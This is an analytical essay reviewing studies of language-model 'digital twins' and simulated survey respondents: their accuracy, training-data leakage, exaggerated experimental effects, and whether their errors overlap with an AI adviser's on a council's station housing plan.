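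City staff could not easily correct for the agents' bias by intuition. The team asked 68 experts, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the average results for people and for agents in five of the studies. Their predictions were generally less accurate for the agents.

### The reply from the interview study

Park and colleagues repeated the comparison with a generic agent for 200 of their participants, using a newer base model, Claude Opus 5.5. As the sceptics would expect, the demographic agents gave the same answer as the generic agent more often (75% of the time) than they gave the same answer as the person (61%). But the combined agents, which had both an interview and survey answers, matched the person more often (73%) than the generic agent (64%).

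The same agents did better on stereotyping. They agreed with the person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a demographic agent, whereas agents with only a short self-description agreed with the demographic agent 15.6 points more often than with the person. Accuracy was also more even across groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted education groups was 6.9 points with demographic agents and 2.7 with the combined agents. The gap by income fell from 3.7 points to 2.6. Both of the combined agents' gaps are smaller than the gaps in how consistently the groups themselves answered. Only the gap by religious attendance grew, from 2.7 points to 3.9.

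On 92 questions related to ideology, the combined agents leaned conservative overall by only 0.01 standard deviations. This is reassuring about partisan bias, but it is little evidence that the agents and an AI adviser make different errors. An agent can be too liberal on one question and too conservative on the next, and an adviser may make the same two mistakes.

The combined agents gave the same answer as the generic agent 64% of the time, and some of that agreement also reflects the base model's influence. A generic agent has no information about individuals, so it can't match their answers more often than the sample's most common answer does, which is 59% of the time. An agent that always answered as its person did would therefore match the generic agent at most 59% of the time. If the 200 participants resemble the full sample, then in at least 5 of every 100 answers the combined agents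 gave the generic answer when the person gave a different one. They made 27 mistakes in every 100 answers, so the generic agent also made at least a sixth of those mistakes.

The same calculation for demographic agents gives at least 16 of 39 mistakes. Both are minimums, and the true numbers could be much higher. An adviser trained on similar text is probably most likely to repeat mistakes of this kind.

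### Why the two tests disagree

The choice of questions probably explains more of the disagreement than the choice of base model does. In both projects, a conventional statistical model did about as well as the agents or somewhat better. On the General Social Survey, Park and colleagues found that a statistical model trained on demographics and other survey answers was 72.6% accurate, almost the same as the combined agents' 72.8%. On the 19 new studies, XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29. Personal information predicted survey answers well but predicted answers in the new studies poorly, with or without a language model.

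One reason is that many questions on the General Social Survey resemble one another. Seven, for example, ask about abortion in different circumstances. Park and colleagues removed the questions they were asking from the agent's survey history, but asked at most four at a time. An agent predicting someone's answer to one abortion question therefore still had that person's answers to at least three others. The 500 answers in the 19-study test were mostly about personality and thinking skills, and few are that closely related to whether someone would accept hiring by algorithm.

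Similar questions can't be the whole explanation, because agents with only an interview had no survey answers and still reached 69.4%. Interviews may contain more useful information than personality tests. However, the reversal from 75% and 61% to 64% and 73% is for agents with both sources, so it doesn't show the effect of an interview alone.

The newer base model may have helped Park and colleagues, but newer models did not improve the agents' results in the 19 studies. An earlier version of *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* lists Gemini 3 Pro among the alternatives the team tried, and GPT-4.1 still gave the best results overall.

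The two projects also measured accuracy differently. Park and colleagues counted exact matches on most questions, while the 19-study test measured distance along the scale. Measuring distance favors a generic agent, because one that answers 4 on every seven-point question is never off by more than half the scale, although it may seldom match anyone exactly. This makes the generic agent harder to beat in the 19 studies, but it can't explain why the correlation across people was 0.197 in those studies and 0.64 on the survey's ordered questions. The 0.64 is a kind of correlation that tends to be higher than the ordinary kind, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference.

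The station plan is closer to the 19 studies than to the General Social Survey, because it is a new proposal and a resident's history might contain nothing about local housing. The council could make the task more like the survey by having interviewers ask residents about past building projects, parking and the people they would like to see move in. The agents would then have answers to related questions to work from.

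### Whether the answers fit together as people's do

An agent can match many of a person's answers and still combine them in ways that people rarely do. Zhang and Ma (2026) examined this in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, using methods psychologists developed to check questionnaires. They rebuilt the *Twin-2K-500* agents with six other base models and got accuracies of 68% to 72%, about the same as the original agents. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions for one person were much higher.

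They then had agents complete a questionnaire on the Big Five, the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. Agents given a full history did best, but agents given only a selection of answers closely related to personality did almost as well. Agents given only demographic facts did worse. As in the comparison between the 19 studies and the survey, the relevance of the information mattered more than the amount.

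Zhang and Ma also checked whether the agents' answers grouped the questions the same way people's answers did. In people's answers, for instance, questions about being talkative go with questions about being outgoing. Agents running on Gemma 4 31B reproduced all five groups however much information they had. Most agents running on other models reproduced the groups only in part.

The next, stricter test was whether each question was tied to its trait equally strongly for agents and for people. If it isn't, the same difference in scores can mean different things in the two groups. None of the agents passed, even with a full history. The ties differed significantly for more than half of the questions and were often stronger among the agents, meaning that the agents often answered more like textbook examples of a trait than real people do.

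Political and social attitudes show a similar pattern. Park and colleagues measured how strongly answers to pairs of survey questions correlated, ignoring the sign. The average correlation was 0.12 among participants, 0.21 among combined agents and 0.36 among demographic agents. Any method of prediction would produce some of this excess, since their conventional statistical model also made the correlations too strong, by a factor of 1.45 compared with 1.74 for the combined agents. The combined agents' attitudes also followed ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.26 for participants.

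Real residents' views don't always follow their ideology. A conservative homeowner might support the station plan because her son can't afford to live nearby, and a liberal renter might oppose it because of the building noise. A simulated population whose attitudes follow ideology too closely will contain too few people like these. Its total support could still be right if the missing supporters and opponents were equal in number. But if the base model associates support for building near stations with liberals, simulated support will depend too heavily on how many liberals live in the city, and an adviser with the same association will make the same mistake.

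## Whether the gains hold on questions that training text does not already answer

The General Social Survey has run since 1972, and newspapers, textbooks and thousands of academic papers have discussed its results, so a language model learns a lot in training about how Americans answer it. But the planning staff have only just written the station plan, and nobody has asked the public about it. The best accuracy figures for anchored agents come from the old survey, so the council needs to know how much of that accuracy would carry over to a new proposal.

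### Leakage and overlap

An agent may get a question right because the answer was in the base model's training text, which is leakage, or because it was in the person's own interview. Both make a test too easy, but they have very different consequences for a council checking an adviser.

Suppose a resident mentioned in her interview that she had signed a petition for more flats near the station. Her agent can easily predict that she supports the plan, but it does so using information that came from her and that the adviser does not have. Now suppose that the training text of the agents' base model contained a newspaper poll in which 60% of residents supported flats near stations. The adviser's training text probably contained the same poll. The agents and the adviser would agree, and the council would in effect count one poll twice.

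*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* points to possible leakage in both earlier tests of anchored agents, the interview study and the first test of *Twin-2K-500*. Both tests used a fairly narrow set of well-known surveys and experiments, which may overlap with the base models' training text.

Published survey percentages can't explain the interview study's results on their own. A model that had memorised them could give the most common answer to each question, but couldn't identify which people answered differently. Park and colleagues found that the most common answers in the 2022 General Social Survey matched their participants' answers 56.3% of the time on the 132 questions they could compare. Agents with both an interview and survey answers reached 72.8% on the full set of 150. The base model is also very unlikely to have been trained on the participants' own answers, because the researchers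 have not made them public.

Training text can also leak answers more subtly, by showing which ones tend to go together. The General Social Survey releases each respondent's anonymised answers, and decades of research describe patterns in them, such as how weekly churchgoers answer questions about abortion. A model that has learned these patterns can turn one remark in an interview into many correct survey answers. A good simulation should make such inferences, but training text makes them unusually easy on this survey. Nobody has published an account of who favours six-storey buildings near this city's stations, so the model would have to rely on looser generalisations about housing, and the adviser would probably use the same ones.

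### From transcript to answer

Before scoring their agents, Park and colleagues looked for questions that the prompt might already answer. They screened 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped too much with another question. The screen took out near-duplicates but left in questions that were only related, including the seven about abortion.

Comparing questions can miss some answers, because people volunteer things that nobody asked about. Park and colleagues estimate that the model could retrieve a stated answer for about one question in ten and infer one from related remarks for about four in ten, so the other half of the answers had to come from another source.

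The accuracy figures give a rough idea of where. Suppose that on this half the interview is no help, so that the agents score 60.4%, the same as demographic agents. Suppose also that on the retrieved tenth they match the participants' own retest agreement of 79.5%. To reach their overall 69.4%, the interview agents would then have to score about 78% on the inferred questions, which is almost as consistent as the participants themselves. That seems too good for guesses based on passing remarks. (The calculation assumes that the three groups of questions are equally hard, which may be wrong.)

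A likelier explanation is that interviews also help with questions on which they contain no specific evidence. A two-hour interview gives a general impression of someone, for example through how they describe their parents and whether they blame themselves or the government for losing a job. The model can use this impression to identify a type of person and predict what people of that type usually think. The adviser lacks that impression, but it may share the model's errors about what such people think.

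Agents can rarely retrieve an answer about a new proposal from the interviews, since residents can't have stated an opinion of a plan that didn't exist. On the figures above, if the tenth of questions answered by retrieval instead had no specific evidence, accuracy would fall only from 69.4% to 67.5%. If the interviews also supported an inference on only one question in ten instead of four, accuracy would fall to about 62%, hardly better than for demographic agents. So the gains from interviews depend mostly on whether people talked about things related to the new question.

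### A classic experiment and a new one

Some of the studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* used designs from published research, while others used unpublished or completely new designs. Both groups included tests of default effects, which are people's tendency to stay with whatever happens if they do nothing. For example, employees are more likely to save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically than when they have to sign up. The agents reproduced the effect in a classic design but failed to reproduce the result of a new one.

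Leakage would produce this pattern, because a model that has seen many descriptions of the classic experiment can give the expected answers without using the person's history. But a single pair of designs is weak evidence, since the new design may have differed from the old one in other ways, such as how much the choice mattered to people. Having seen a result in training also doesn't guarantee that agents will reproduce it. In the first test of *Twin-2K-500*, agents reproduced only about half of the effects that people showed in well-known experiments.

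A cleaner test would keep the structure of a classic experiment but change every detail that makes it recognisable. For example, an experiment on retirement plans could become one on a residents' parking scheme, with some people enrolled unless they object and others left out unless they apply. If people showed the default effect in both versions but agents reproduced it only for retirement, leakage from the training text would be the obvious explanation.

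Once a study's data are public, later models may train on them. *Twin-2K-500* put its participants' answers online, where they have been downloaded about 15,000 times, and the data from the 19 later studies are public too. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, just as those studies were starting, so it can't have learned from their results. A model trained in 2026 could have, and if it simulated the same participants, a higher score might mean only that it had trained on their answers. There is little sign of this so far, since Zhang and Ma got about the same accuracy when they rebuilt the agents with six other models.

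### Verasight's tests

Verasight, an online survey company, has tested simulated respondents repeatedly since 2025. In its first test, which Morris and colleagues describe, GPT-4o-mini answered as each of 1,500 real respondents, using only their demographic traits and party. The simulated figure for Donald Trump's approval was about four points off. Another question, close to the council's own, asked whether people would prefer to limit local zoning rules to build more homes or leave the rules unchanged. The model put the wrong side ahead, overstated support for both sides, and gave almost no "don't know" answers.

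Those were demographic agents running on a small model. In its second test, Verasight switched to the larger GPT-5 and added each person's voting history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. The changes improved some answers and made others worse.

For the next political test, Verasight invited pollsters and market researchers to submit their own questions. *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* (Morris and Leff, 2026) compares the answers of 2,000 adults with those of GPT-5.2, which was given each person's demographic traits, ideology, party and 2024 vote. On 52 questions with a single answer, the simulated percentage for each answer option was off by an average of 14.5 points. The average was 12.1 points for political questions and 23.4 for questions about health care. The model did so badly on questions that allowed several answers that Morris and Leff left them out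 of the main analysis. It never chose four of the options, each of which more than 30% of people ticked.

In June 2026, Morris and colleagues published results from the strongest system they could build. They based its agents on 1,000 records of adult citizens from a large Census Bureau survey, rather than on people who had told Verasight about themselves. Each agent had a real person's age, sex, race, education, income and location. The records contain no political attitudes, so the team used about 15,000 of Verasight's own interviews to statistically predict each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each agent was to choose each answer to 16 questions.

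These agents therefore fall between demographic agents and anchored agents. They have more detail than demographic agents, but nobody checked whether any real person held the combination of attitudes in the prompt. The test can't show what a two-hour interview would have added.

The table below gives the results for nine questions. Verasight reports the average error per answer option, which makes questions with many options look easier because the same total error is divided among more options. The last column corrects for this by giving the percentage of simulated answers that would have to change to match the real results, which is half the error per option multiplied by the number of options.

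| Subject of the question | Options | Error per option (points) | Simulated answers that would have to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 3 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Trump's approval | 3 | 2.1 | 3% |
| Military operations in Iran | 3 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Skilled immigration | 5 | 4.1 | 10% |
| Deporting all undocumented immigrants | 3 | 9.2 | 14% |
| Taxing corporations and high earners | 6 | 6.1 | 18% |
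| Federal budget | 4 | 11.0 | 22% |
| Voting for a new party | 5 | 10.1 | 25% |
| Having heard about the strike on Venezuela | 5 | 12.8 | 32% |

Verasight says its worst question was about seven times as far off as its best, but the ratio is about twelve by the measure in the last column. On average across all 16 questions, about 14% of the simulated answers would have to change, compared with about 43% in the January test, although that test's questions covered many more subjects. Using 5,000 agents instead of 500 reduced the average error per option only from 6.8 points to 6.7, as one would expect if the agents share the same error.

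On Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, the system was nearly as accurate as a fresh poll of 1,000 people. Morris and colleagues point out that many such polls already exist, so it's unclear what the simulation adds. The same problem arises when agents are used to check an AI adviser. The adviser can already estimate the president's approval from published polls, so the council gains very little when agents confirm that estimate.

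### How much of the error came from the imputed attitudes

Verasight's system used imputed attitudes, which introduced error that real people's histories would have removed. Morris and colleagues try to estimate the size of this error. They find that the imputed attitudes differed from the real national figures by an average of 3.6 points, subtract this from the overall error of 6.6 points, and attribute the remaining 3.0 points to the language model.

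Subtracting 3.6 from 6.6 probably understates the language model's error. The 3.6 points are the error on the five imputed attitudes, while the 6.6 are the error on 16 other questions. Even if the two were comparable, independent errors usually combine through their squares, which would make the model's part about 5.5 points. The team also weighted the agents so that their attitudes matched those of real people overall, which may have removed much of the imputation error before it could affect the answers. Agents with people's true attitudes would therefore probably still have missed by several points on these questions.

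Imputation may also explain why the system made Democrats and Republicans too similar, when most other tests find the opposite. In Pew's test, for example, Smith reports exaggerated differences between groups. The system's average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans. Verasight predicted each agent's party, ideology and vote with separate statistical models. These traits are closely linked in real people, but separate predictions can weaken the link and produce, for example, Republicans with liberal views. One published example prompt describes a "very liberal" independent who didn't vote in 2024. Such people exist, but a population with too many mixed profiles would look less divided than the real one.

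The prompt's instructions may have caused some of the errors. The researchers told the model that people should answer "don't know" 2% to 5% of the time on presidential approval, for example, and 18% to 35% of the time on less familiar policies. Their examples of less familiar policies were the budget, support for new parties, and statehood for Washington, DC, and questions on these subjects were among the five with the largest errors. If fewer than 18% of people actually answered "don't know" to those questions, the instructions caused part of the error.

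### Giving agents the news

A base model has no information about events after its training, so Morris and colleagues added a research summary of current news to the agents' prompts. Most of the answers got worse. The agents treated the summary and its estimate of national opinion as instructions for how to answer, and their answers became too alike.

The council would face the same difficulty, because its staff have to describe the station plan to the agents. If the staff copied the adviser's briefing, including its prediction of how popular the plan will be, the agents' answers might follow that prediction. The staff could test for this by giving some agents a briefing that predicts strong support and others one that predicts strong opposition, then comparing their answers.

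A second remedy worked better. The researchers had the language model investigate each question and estimate the national result directly, without role-playing a person. They then shifted all the agents' answers so that the combined result was halfway between the agents' original result and the direct estimate. This helped most on difficult questions about recent events.

This may be a good method for a pollster, but it would damage the council's check, because the direct estimate is the kind of forecast an adviser makes. Suppose the simulation's errors are as large as the adviser's and have a correlation of 0.7 with them. If the staff moved the simulated result halfway to the adviser's forecast, the correlation would rise to 0.92, but a council that looked only at accuracy would count the change as an improvement because the typical error would fall by about 8%.

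Combining answers from GPT and Claude barely changed the overall error. Morris and colleagues infer that the two families of models share the remaining biases.

### Whether newness is the real difficulty

The individual results of these tests don't divide neatly into small errors on old questions and large errors on new ones. In the January test, one question was about visiting "Trump Land", a theme park that doesn't exist. The training text is unlikely to have contained a poll about it, yet the average error was only 3.8 points. Deportation has been polled constantly, yet the June system was off by 9.2 points on it.

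Party explains much of this. Interest in a Trump theme park presumably depends on people's opinion of Trump, which the model could infer from their vote. Whether someone has had inadequate medical care depends little on party, and the January test was off by 30 points on that question. Morris and Leff conclude that a simulation can work only if the model has information about how different groups behave on a subject and the groups differ in predictable ways.

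The two questions about military action in the June test fit this explanation. The Iran question was whether the operation was a good use of taxpayers' money, and people who know only that it was Trump's decision can guess fairly well how Republicans and Democrats would answer. The Venezuela question was how much people had heard about the strike. Party is a poor guide to that, and the strike happened after the model was trained, so it is hard to tell how much of the 12.8-point error came from the event being new and how much from the type of question.

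Views on zoning are probably harder to predict than views on the theme park, since residents' opinions on housing don't always follow party. A resident's opinion of the station plan may depend less on her party than on whether she owns her home, where she parks and how close she lives to the station.

Some of the January test's largest errors were on questions about people's own experiences. Interviewers can ask about those, which gives anchored agents an advantage that Verasight's tests could not measure. If residents' reactions to the station plan depend mainly on such facts, and the interviews cover them, anchored agents could do much better than Verasight's. The 19 studies in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* are a reason not to expect too much. Their agents had real people's long histories, but the agents' averages still differed significantly from people's on most outcomes.

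When opinion follows party, a simulation can be accurate on a new question and still add little, because an adviser with the city's voting data can make the same inference. The check is most useful when the answer depends on something that only the residents have revealed, so the council can't tell from an overall accuracy figure whether the agents are useful. Comparing anchored agents with demographic agents on each type of question would be a better test. If both predict the same support for the station plan, the interviews have probably added little to the city-wide result.

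### Pew's study and the testers' interests

Pew Research Center's September 2026 study compared simulated respondents with the results of high-quality polls and found that digital twins were poor at estimating the public mood. Pew publishes its polls, so leakage could help a language model on the older ones. The study has separate chapters on "timely and topical" questions and on respondents' factual knowledge. Both subjects matter for a council, because a real resident may never have heard of the station plan, or may wrongly believe that it would put a tower next to every house. A simulated resident who has just read an accurate briefing may not make the same mistake.

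Smith and the other Pew researchers, like Verasight's, work for an organisation that surveys real people. Verasight sells access to its survey panel and would lose business if simulated respondents worked well. Pew is a nonprofit, but it has taken a public position. In *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, Deane (2026) writes that real people answer Pew's surveys and that it does not use AI to model public opinion. Some of the interview study's researchers have the opposite interest, because they have a stake in Simile. Verasight did publish its question wording and an example of its full prompt, which makes it easier for others to look for flaws like the ones above.

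### Answers that don't exist yet

The surest protection against leakage is to test agents on events that haven't happened when they make their predictions, such as elections. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares simulated survey data with the results of 14 races. The simulated data typically missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. (Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give large misses more weight.) With only 14 races, a gap of this size could be due to chance. Elections are also a favourable case for simulation, because votes closely follow party and past results are public.

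Long-running panels could provide a test closer to the council's problem. The Dutch LISS panel, for example, has sent questionnaires to members of the same households since 2007. Researchers could build an agent from someone's answers up to 2024, choose a base model whose training ended in 2025, and see how well the agent predicts that person's answers from 2026, which could not have been in the training text.

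Such a test can still be too easy, because panels repeat many of their questions. If someone has rated their trust in parliament every year for a decade, an agent can do well by repeating the latest rating. Researchers should compare the agent's accuracy with the accuracy of copying the person's previous answer, and report separately on questions the panel had never asked. A question about a newly announced pension reform would be a much better guide to how the agents might handle the station plan.

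The same test could also measure whether the agents' errors are independent of an AI adviser's if the researchers recorded the adviser's forecasts for the new questions before the 2026 answers arrived. Running the test with demographic agents as well would show whether people's own histories made the agents' errors less correlated with the adviser's or only made them smaller.

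## Whether a portrait of a person predicts that person's reaction to a change

Most tests so far compared an agent's opinion with a person's at a single moment. The council also needs to know how residents will react to a change, such as whether opponents of the station plan would support it if rents fell, or whether owners near a station would sell to a developer.

A belief here is a person's current view, such as a resident's rating of 3 out of 10 for taller buildings in her neighbourhood. A belief update is the change in that rating after she learns something. Suppose two residents both give a 3, one because she thinks new flats push up rents and the other because he already struggles to park. If the station plan brings rents down, she may move to 7 while he stays at 3. Agents that gave both residents a 3 beforehand would have been right about their beliefs but could still get her update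 wrong by four points.

An agent can also get every update right while getting every current opinion wrong. If it rates everything one point too high, subtracting the earlier rating from the later one removes the extra point. Neither kind of accuracy guarantees the other, so researchers have to measure updates separately.

### A test that includes zoning

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, measured both for three policy subjects: healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning. They recruited more than 120 people online and kept 54 after removing those whose answers were too short or repetitive. Each person filled in a questionnaire, then a chatbot interviewed them about their views and followed up on the reasons they gave. The test has 1,742 items.

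Of these, 356 are about current beliefs. The model has to infer from the interview how the person thinks one thing affects another, for instance whether more reliable technology would make them more or less favourable to cameras. The other 1,386 are about updates and come from scenarios in the questionnaire. In one zoning scenario, the city allows more apartments in low-density areas, rents drop by 10% to 15% and decent places become easier to find. Participants then rated their support for bigger apartment buildings again, from 1 to 10. They also rated how much reasons such as parking or noise on their own block mattered to them, from 1 to 5. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two points of the participant's rating on the 10-point scale, or within one point on the 5-point scale.

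GPT-4o got 74.7% of the belief items right and 63.1% of the update items. People who answered again 14 days later matched their earlier answers on 84.8% of the belief items and 85.7% of the update items, although these figures come from only 13 people.

Belief items and update items use different scoring, so their raw percentages are hard to compare. Always giving the most common answer scores 65.8% on beliefs and 58.2% on updates. On beliefs, GPT-4o closed 47% of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, but on updates it closed only 18%.

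Newer models did somewhat better overall, but not clearly better on updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 76.0% on beliefs and GPT-5.1 scored 73.4%. On updates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest score, 68.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, scored 67.6% and GPT-5.1 scored 67.1%. With so few participants, the differences among these three scores could be chance. The gap between models and people is better supported, since no model's 95% interval on updates goes above 72.7% and the interval for people starts at 80.9%. Both of the newer models date from late 2025, and later ones may have narrowed the gap.

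Most of the update items are about reasons, which matter less to a council than support. On the support items alone, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 75.1% of the time and GPT-4o 70.5%. Even these scores may overstate the models' ability to predict reactions, because many people's ratings barely change. *HugAgent* does not include the simplest baseline, predicting that each person's rating will stay the same.

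The errors suggest that the models often did something close to that. Li and colleagues separated judging whether a person's view would change from judging the direction of the change. On healthcare, GPT-4o was right about whether a view would change only 49% of the time, but when both the person's view and the model's prediction changed, they changed in the same direction 89% of the time. When people answered twice, the corresponding figures were 80% and 97%. The model's usual error was to leave a view unchanged when the person had changed it.

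On zoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% at predicting whether a person's view would change and 92% at predicting the direction of change. These figures are rough, because the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 21 cases. If the council's agents behave similarly, they may correctly predict that lower rents would make residents more favourable to the station plan. They would be much less reliable at predicting how many residents would change their minds, which could decide a close vote.

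### Which interview helps

Li and colleagues also changed whose interview GPT-4o received and what it was about.

| What the prompt contained | Beliefs | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| Another person's interview on the same topic | 54.5% | 39.3% |
| The person's own interview on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| The person's own interview on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |

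A resident's own interview improved the prediction, but another resident's interview did not, so the improvement depends on information about that particular resident rather than on extra text about zoning. This is encouraging for a council that wants its agents to have information the adviser lacks.

The interview also has to be on the right topic. Models given a person's interview about a different topic predicted that person's beliefs about as well as models given demographic facts, and predicted updates only slightly better than random guessing (43.1%). Li and colleagues conclude that the models match material within a topic and do not work out how a particular person reasons. There was a pattern to find in at least one case, since one participant's worries about crime and dislike of redistribution appeared in their answers on all three subjects.

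The life-story interviews that Park and colleagues used are more like an interview on a different topic, but they are much longer and broader than those in *HugAgent*. The third row of the table therefore probably understates what they would contribute.

Giving the model more of the interview made little difference to its accuracy on updates. GPT-4o scored 64.2% with five questions and answers and 63.1% with the full transcript. Its score on beliefs rose from 71.7% to 74.7%. In a further test on surveillance, the team kept the first seven exchanges and replaced the rest with unrelated talk about the weather. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved, but it dropped sharply when they removed the first seven exchanges instead.

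One of the published zoning interviews suggests why. When first asked how far they support or oppose higher-density housing, the participant says they oppose it completely because of crime. Many of the next 26 answers return to crime, so the first answer already gives the model most of the useful information.

Park and colleagues found something similar for survey questions. Randomly removing 80% of each transcript lowered their interview agents' accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

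Ten minutes of interviewing residents about housing might therefore help the council more than two hours of interviewing them about their lives. The interviewer should also ask what would change a resident's mind, because that is where the woman worried about rents differs from the man worried about parking.

### Five experiments

Asking people how they would react to a scenario works only if they know. An experiment avoids this problem by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of something and comparing their answers. Park and colleagues repeated five published experiments with their 1,052 participants, then with the agents.

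The table gives each effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The combined agents had both an interview and survey answers.

| What differed between versions, and what people then judged or did | People | Combined agents | Agents with a short self-description | Demographic agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a nursing-home worker caused harm on purpose; interest in assigning blame | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.51 | 2.52 |
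| Whether a coin flip or a person denied them a bonus; how upset they expected to be | 0.37 | 2.71 | 3.67 | 5.61 |
| Whether they recalled stepping into a conflict between friends; how much good stepping in did | 0.90 | 5.18 | 6.87 | 7.38 |
| Whether a stranger had any personal details; willingness to harm him for money | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Whether they were in a weak or strong bargaining position; offering a free sample of their work | 0.33 | 1.62 | 1.91 | 32.37 |

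Demographic agents exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and combined agents by 4.9. This is partly because agents in the same group answer too much alike, which makes the spread of answers that d divides by too small. The small spread explains about half of the exaggeration for demographic agents and a little over a third for combined agents. The rest comes from differences between the groups' averages that are too large. In the bargaining experiment, all 513 demographic agents in one group gave the same answer, and all but one of the 539 in the other group gave the opposite.

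These agents overreacted, while the models in *HugAgent* changed their answers too seldom, and the studies' designs may explain the difference. In *HugAgent*, the model had information about a person's earlier views and predicted a new rating, so it could keep to the old position. In the experiments, each agent saw only one version and had no earlier answer to keep to, and the scenario may have been the most striking thing in the prompt. This explanation is a guess, because neither team ran both designs on the same agents. If it is right, the council's result will depend on how the staff ask. Agents that see their own earlier rating of the station plan may react too little to an added promise of new parking, while agents that see only the revised plan may react too much.

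The size of an effect matters whenever the options have different costs. Suppose the council could spend $2 million on a car park to win over opponents of the station plan. It needs to know how many opponents would change their minds, and agents that exaggerate the effect could make the car park look worth the money when it isn't. Dividing every simulated effect by five would not solve this, because the combined agents exaggerated by different amounts, from about 2 to 7 times, across the four experiments with clear effects in people.

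Exaggerated effects would also mislead staff planning a follow-up survey. The interview agents' results imply that 3 to 20 people per group would be enough to detect the effects, but detecting the real effects requires 21 to 145. These ranges exclude the experiment with almost no real effect.

### Where the ordering comes from

If the two plans cost the same, the council only needs to know which would do better, and the agents look much stronger at predicting that. Across the five experiments, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92 for combined agents, 0.94 for agents with only a short self-description, and between 0.91 and 0.94 for interview agents and survey agents. The correlation for demographic agents was only 0.05 because of the single effect of 32.37. It was 0.87 with a measure that limits such extremes.

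All four kinds of agent given more than demographic facts ranked the five experiments by effect size in the same order. Their order matches the people's, except that they put the experiment on blame fourth instead of second. This may not be an error, since the real effects ranked second to fourth are so close that another sample of people could reorder them. The order probably comes from the base model, because agents given a paragraph about a person produced the same one as agents given a two-hour interview.

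If the interviews made the simulated effects less exaggerated without changing which of the two zoning plans ranked higher, the check would be less useful, because the adviser would probably have ranked the plans the same way.

There is little evidence for this. With five experiments, the 95% interval for the combined agents' correlation runs from 0.22 to 0.99. The correlation is about 0.7 without the experiment on conflicts between friends, which had by far the largest real effect. This is too little data to tell whether interviews improve the ordering, worsen it or leave it unchanged. Park and colleagues also chose experiments with effects large enough to detect with 1,000 people, while the difference between two reasonable zoning plans might be small.

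Leakage is another concern, because all five experiments appeared in a leading journal between 2015 and 2017 and the base model has probably seen descriptions of the results. There is a hint of this in the experiment on harming a stranger. The original study found that people were more willing to harm someone described without personal details. Park and colleagues' participants showed almost no such effect, and neither did the agents with an interview, alone or combined with survey answers. However, the effect did appear in the demographic agents and the agents with a short self-description.

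People's own accounts seem to have overridden a published result here, as a sceptic of the base model would hope. But it would be unwise to conclude much from one experiment. Agents with only survey answers showed a significant effect in the opposite direction, and a separate replication project found the original effect in other people.

*Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides much more evidence on what a model can do without anchoring. The study's 2024 version covered 476 effects from 70 survey experiments. GPT-4 answered as Americans described only by demographic facts, and the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. The correlation was 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so leakage does not explain the result. As in the five experiments,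 the simulated effects were too large.

So a base model can often tell strong effects from weak ones without interviews. This supports the view that the ordering of effects in Park and colleagues' experiments came from the base model. But it also makes the problem less serious, because sharing an ordering with the adviser does little harm when that ordering is usually right. The problem is limited to cases where the usual expectation is wrong, such as the day-care fines that increased lateness.

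Ranking unrelated experiments is also easier than choosing between similar policies. A story about deliberate harm will obviously provoke a stronger reaction than a small change of wording. The station plan and the fourplex plan both add homes, and residents may disagree about them for local reasons. The 2024 study's predictions were less accurate for "megastudies", which are closer to the council's choice because they compare many interventions aimed at the same outcome.

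The staff could check their ranking against a generic agent's. If the generic agent prefers the station plan and the anchored agents prefer the fourplex plan, something in the residents' interviews probably caused the difference, and the staff can look for it there.

### Choices with money at stake

Selling your house or building on your land involves a great deal of money, unlike saying that you support a zoning plan. The closest test of such choices is a set of five economic games that Park and colleagues' participants played, knowing that one of the games would decide a real bonus.

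In the dictator game, a player divides $5 with a stranger. In the trust game, one player can send some of $3 to another, the researchers triple it, and the second player decides how much to return. The two roles count as two games. In the public goods game, four players each put some of $4 into a pool, which the researchers double and share equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players earn $6 each if both cooperate and $4 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns $2 and the other earns $8.

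Richer accounts of people did not make the agents' predictions more accurate here. On a scale from 0 to 1, demographic agents missed people's choices by an average of 0.27 and combined agents by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21.

The interviews did contain a little information about who would be generous. Within each game, the correlation between predicted and actual choices across people averaged 0.11 for combined agents and 0.04 for demographic agents. The correlation between people's own choices two weeks apart was only 0.44, so part of the difficulty is that people do not play the same way each time. Among 200 participants, 53% of game choices were the same the second time, compared with 80% of survey answers. Park and colleagues suggest that an interview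 may reveal people's values without showing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

The agents also leaned towards the choices that would earn them the most money. A player who cares only about money keeps the whole $5 in the dictator game and puts nothing in the shared pool, since each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the player. Real people are often more generous. On an index of how far average choices lean towards the profitable ones, participants scored 0.013, demographic agents 0.042 and combined agents 0.043. Interviews and survey answers reduced the other seven distortions that Park and colleagues measured, but not this one.

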